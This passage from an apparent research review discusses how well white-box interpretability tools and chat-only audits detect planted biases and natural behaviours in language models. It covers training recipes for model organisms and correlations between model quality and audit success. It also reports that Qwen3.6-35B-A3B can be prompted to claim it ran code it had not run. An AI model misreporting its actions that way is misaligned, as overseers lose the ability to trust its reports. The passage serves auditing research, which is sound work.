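Damage from narrow training can also make white-box tools less effective. The *Pando* models whose abilities recovered most after retraining also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. Among 19 of the Lottery's models, the correlation between logit-lens success and general knowledge was 0.76. Those 19 models share only three behaviours, so the correlation is less certain than it would be if each model had a different behaviour. Narrow training can apparently bias a test in both directions, by leaving traces that make a behaviour easier to read and by causing damage that makes it harder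 to read.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with demographic biases in medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and audited 163 of them. For the gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less in models with better conversation scores (a correlation of −0.40). For a bias towards low doses for Asian patients, it revealed more in models with higher medical accuracy (0.49). A tester therefore can't use the criteria to correct a tool's score, and none of these correlations shows that a model's quality causes a tool to succeed or fail.

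The success of audits by chat alone correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. This supports the concern of Zhong and colleagues about how much a model's outputs reveal without interpretability tools.

For training, Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs over demonstrations, followed by a weighted average with the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

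A lower q brings the model closer to the original but weakens the behaviour. In one model with an age bias, the bias stayed as strong as before at q = 0.8 but became too weak for the test at 0.6 and below.

They advise against mixing in general chat data, which Minder and colleagues had encouraged to remove traces. In the medical models, chat data changed the style of the written reasoning, for example by adding frequent bullet points. These models had almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was little to remove. The two recommendations are compatible if a tester looks for traces first and adds unrelated data only after finding some.

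### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted, whereas even a well-made model organism shows a behaviour that someone chose. An AI agent searches a model's answers to real user prompts for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's language model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

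An AI predictor had to estimate whether each edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues left out the cases in between. The predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability of a yes, either unaided or with up to five calls to a white-box tool.

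Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (which describe an activation in ordinary prose) all failed to improve the predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after an AI agent spent a night trying to optimise the prompts and settings.

The suggested explanation is that a planted behaviour shows up in the activations as something foreign to the prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described that part of the prompt as the cause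 of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Its answer then adds nothing for someone who has already read the conversation. Oracles also give vague or invented answers, though a new training set reduced both faults.

This negative result is compatible with the successes on planted behaviours, because AuditBench tests whether a model's unusual behaviour can be identified, while Karvonen and colleagues ask why a visible behaviour occurred. They also did not let the predictor change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment, so the result does not apply to steering.

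White-box tools are mainly used to suggest hypotheses, so a defender of them could object that the predictor was given one. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that the language model Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the objection, but four cases are too few to settle it.

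Kane and colleagues obtained a positive result on natural behaviour with a tool that fine-tunes a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of its trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't.

The ground truth came from a large automated search by other researchers. The search had found prompts that made the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Fine-tuning with 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% as much false reporting of code runs as full fine-tuning did, and neither of the other two behaviours.

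The comparison with full fine-tuning partly accounts for differences in how easy behaviours are to learn, but a failed search doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit.
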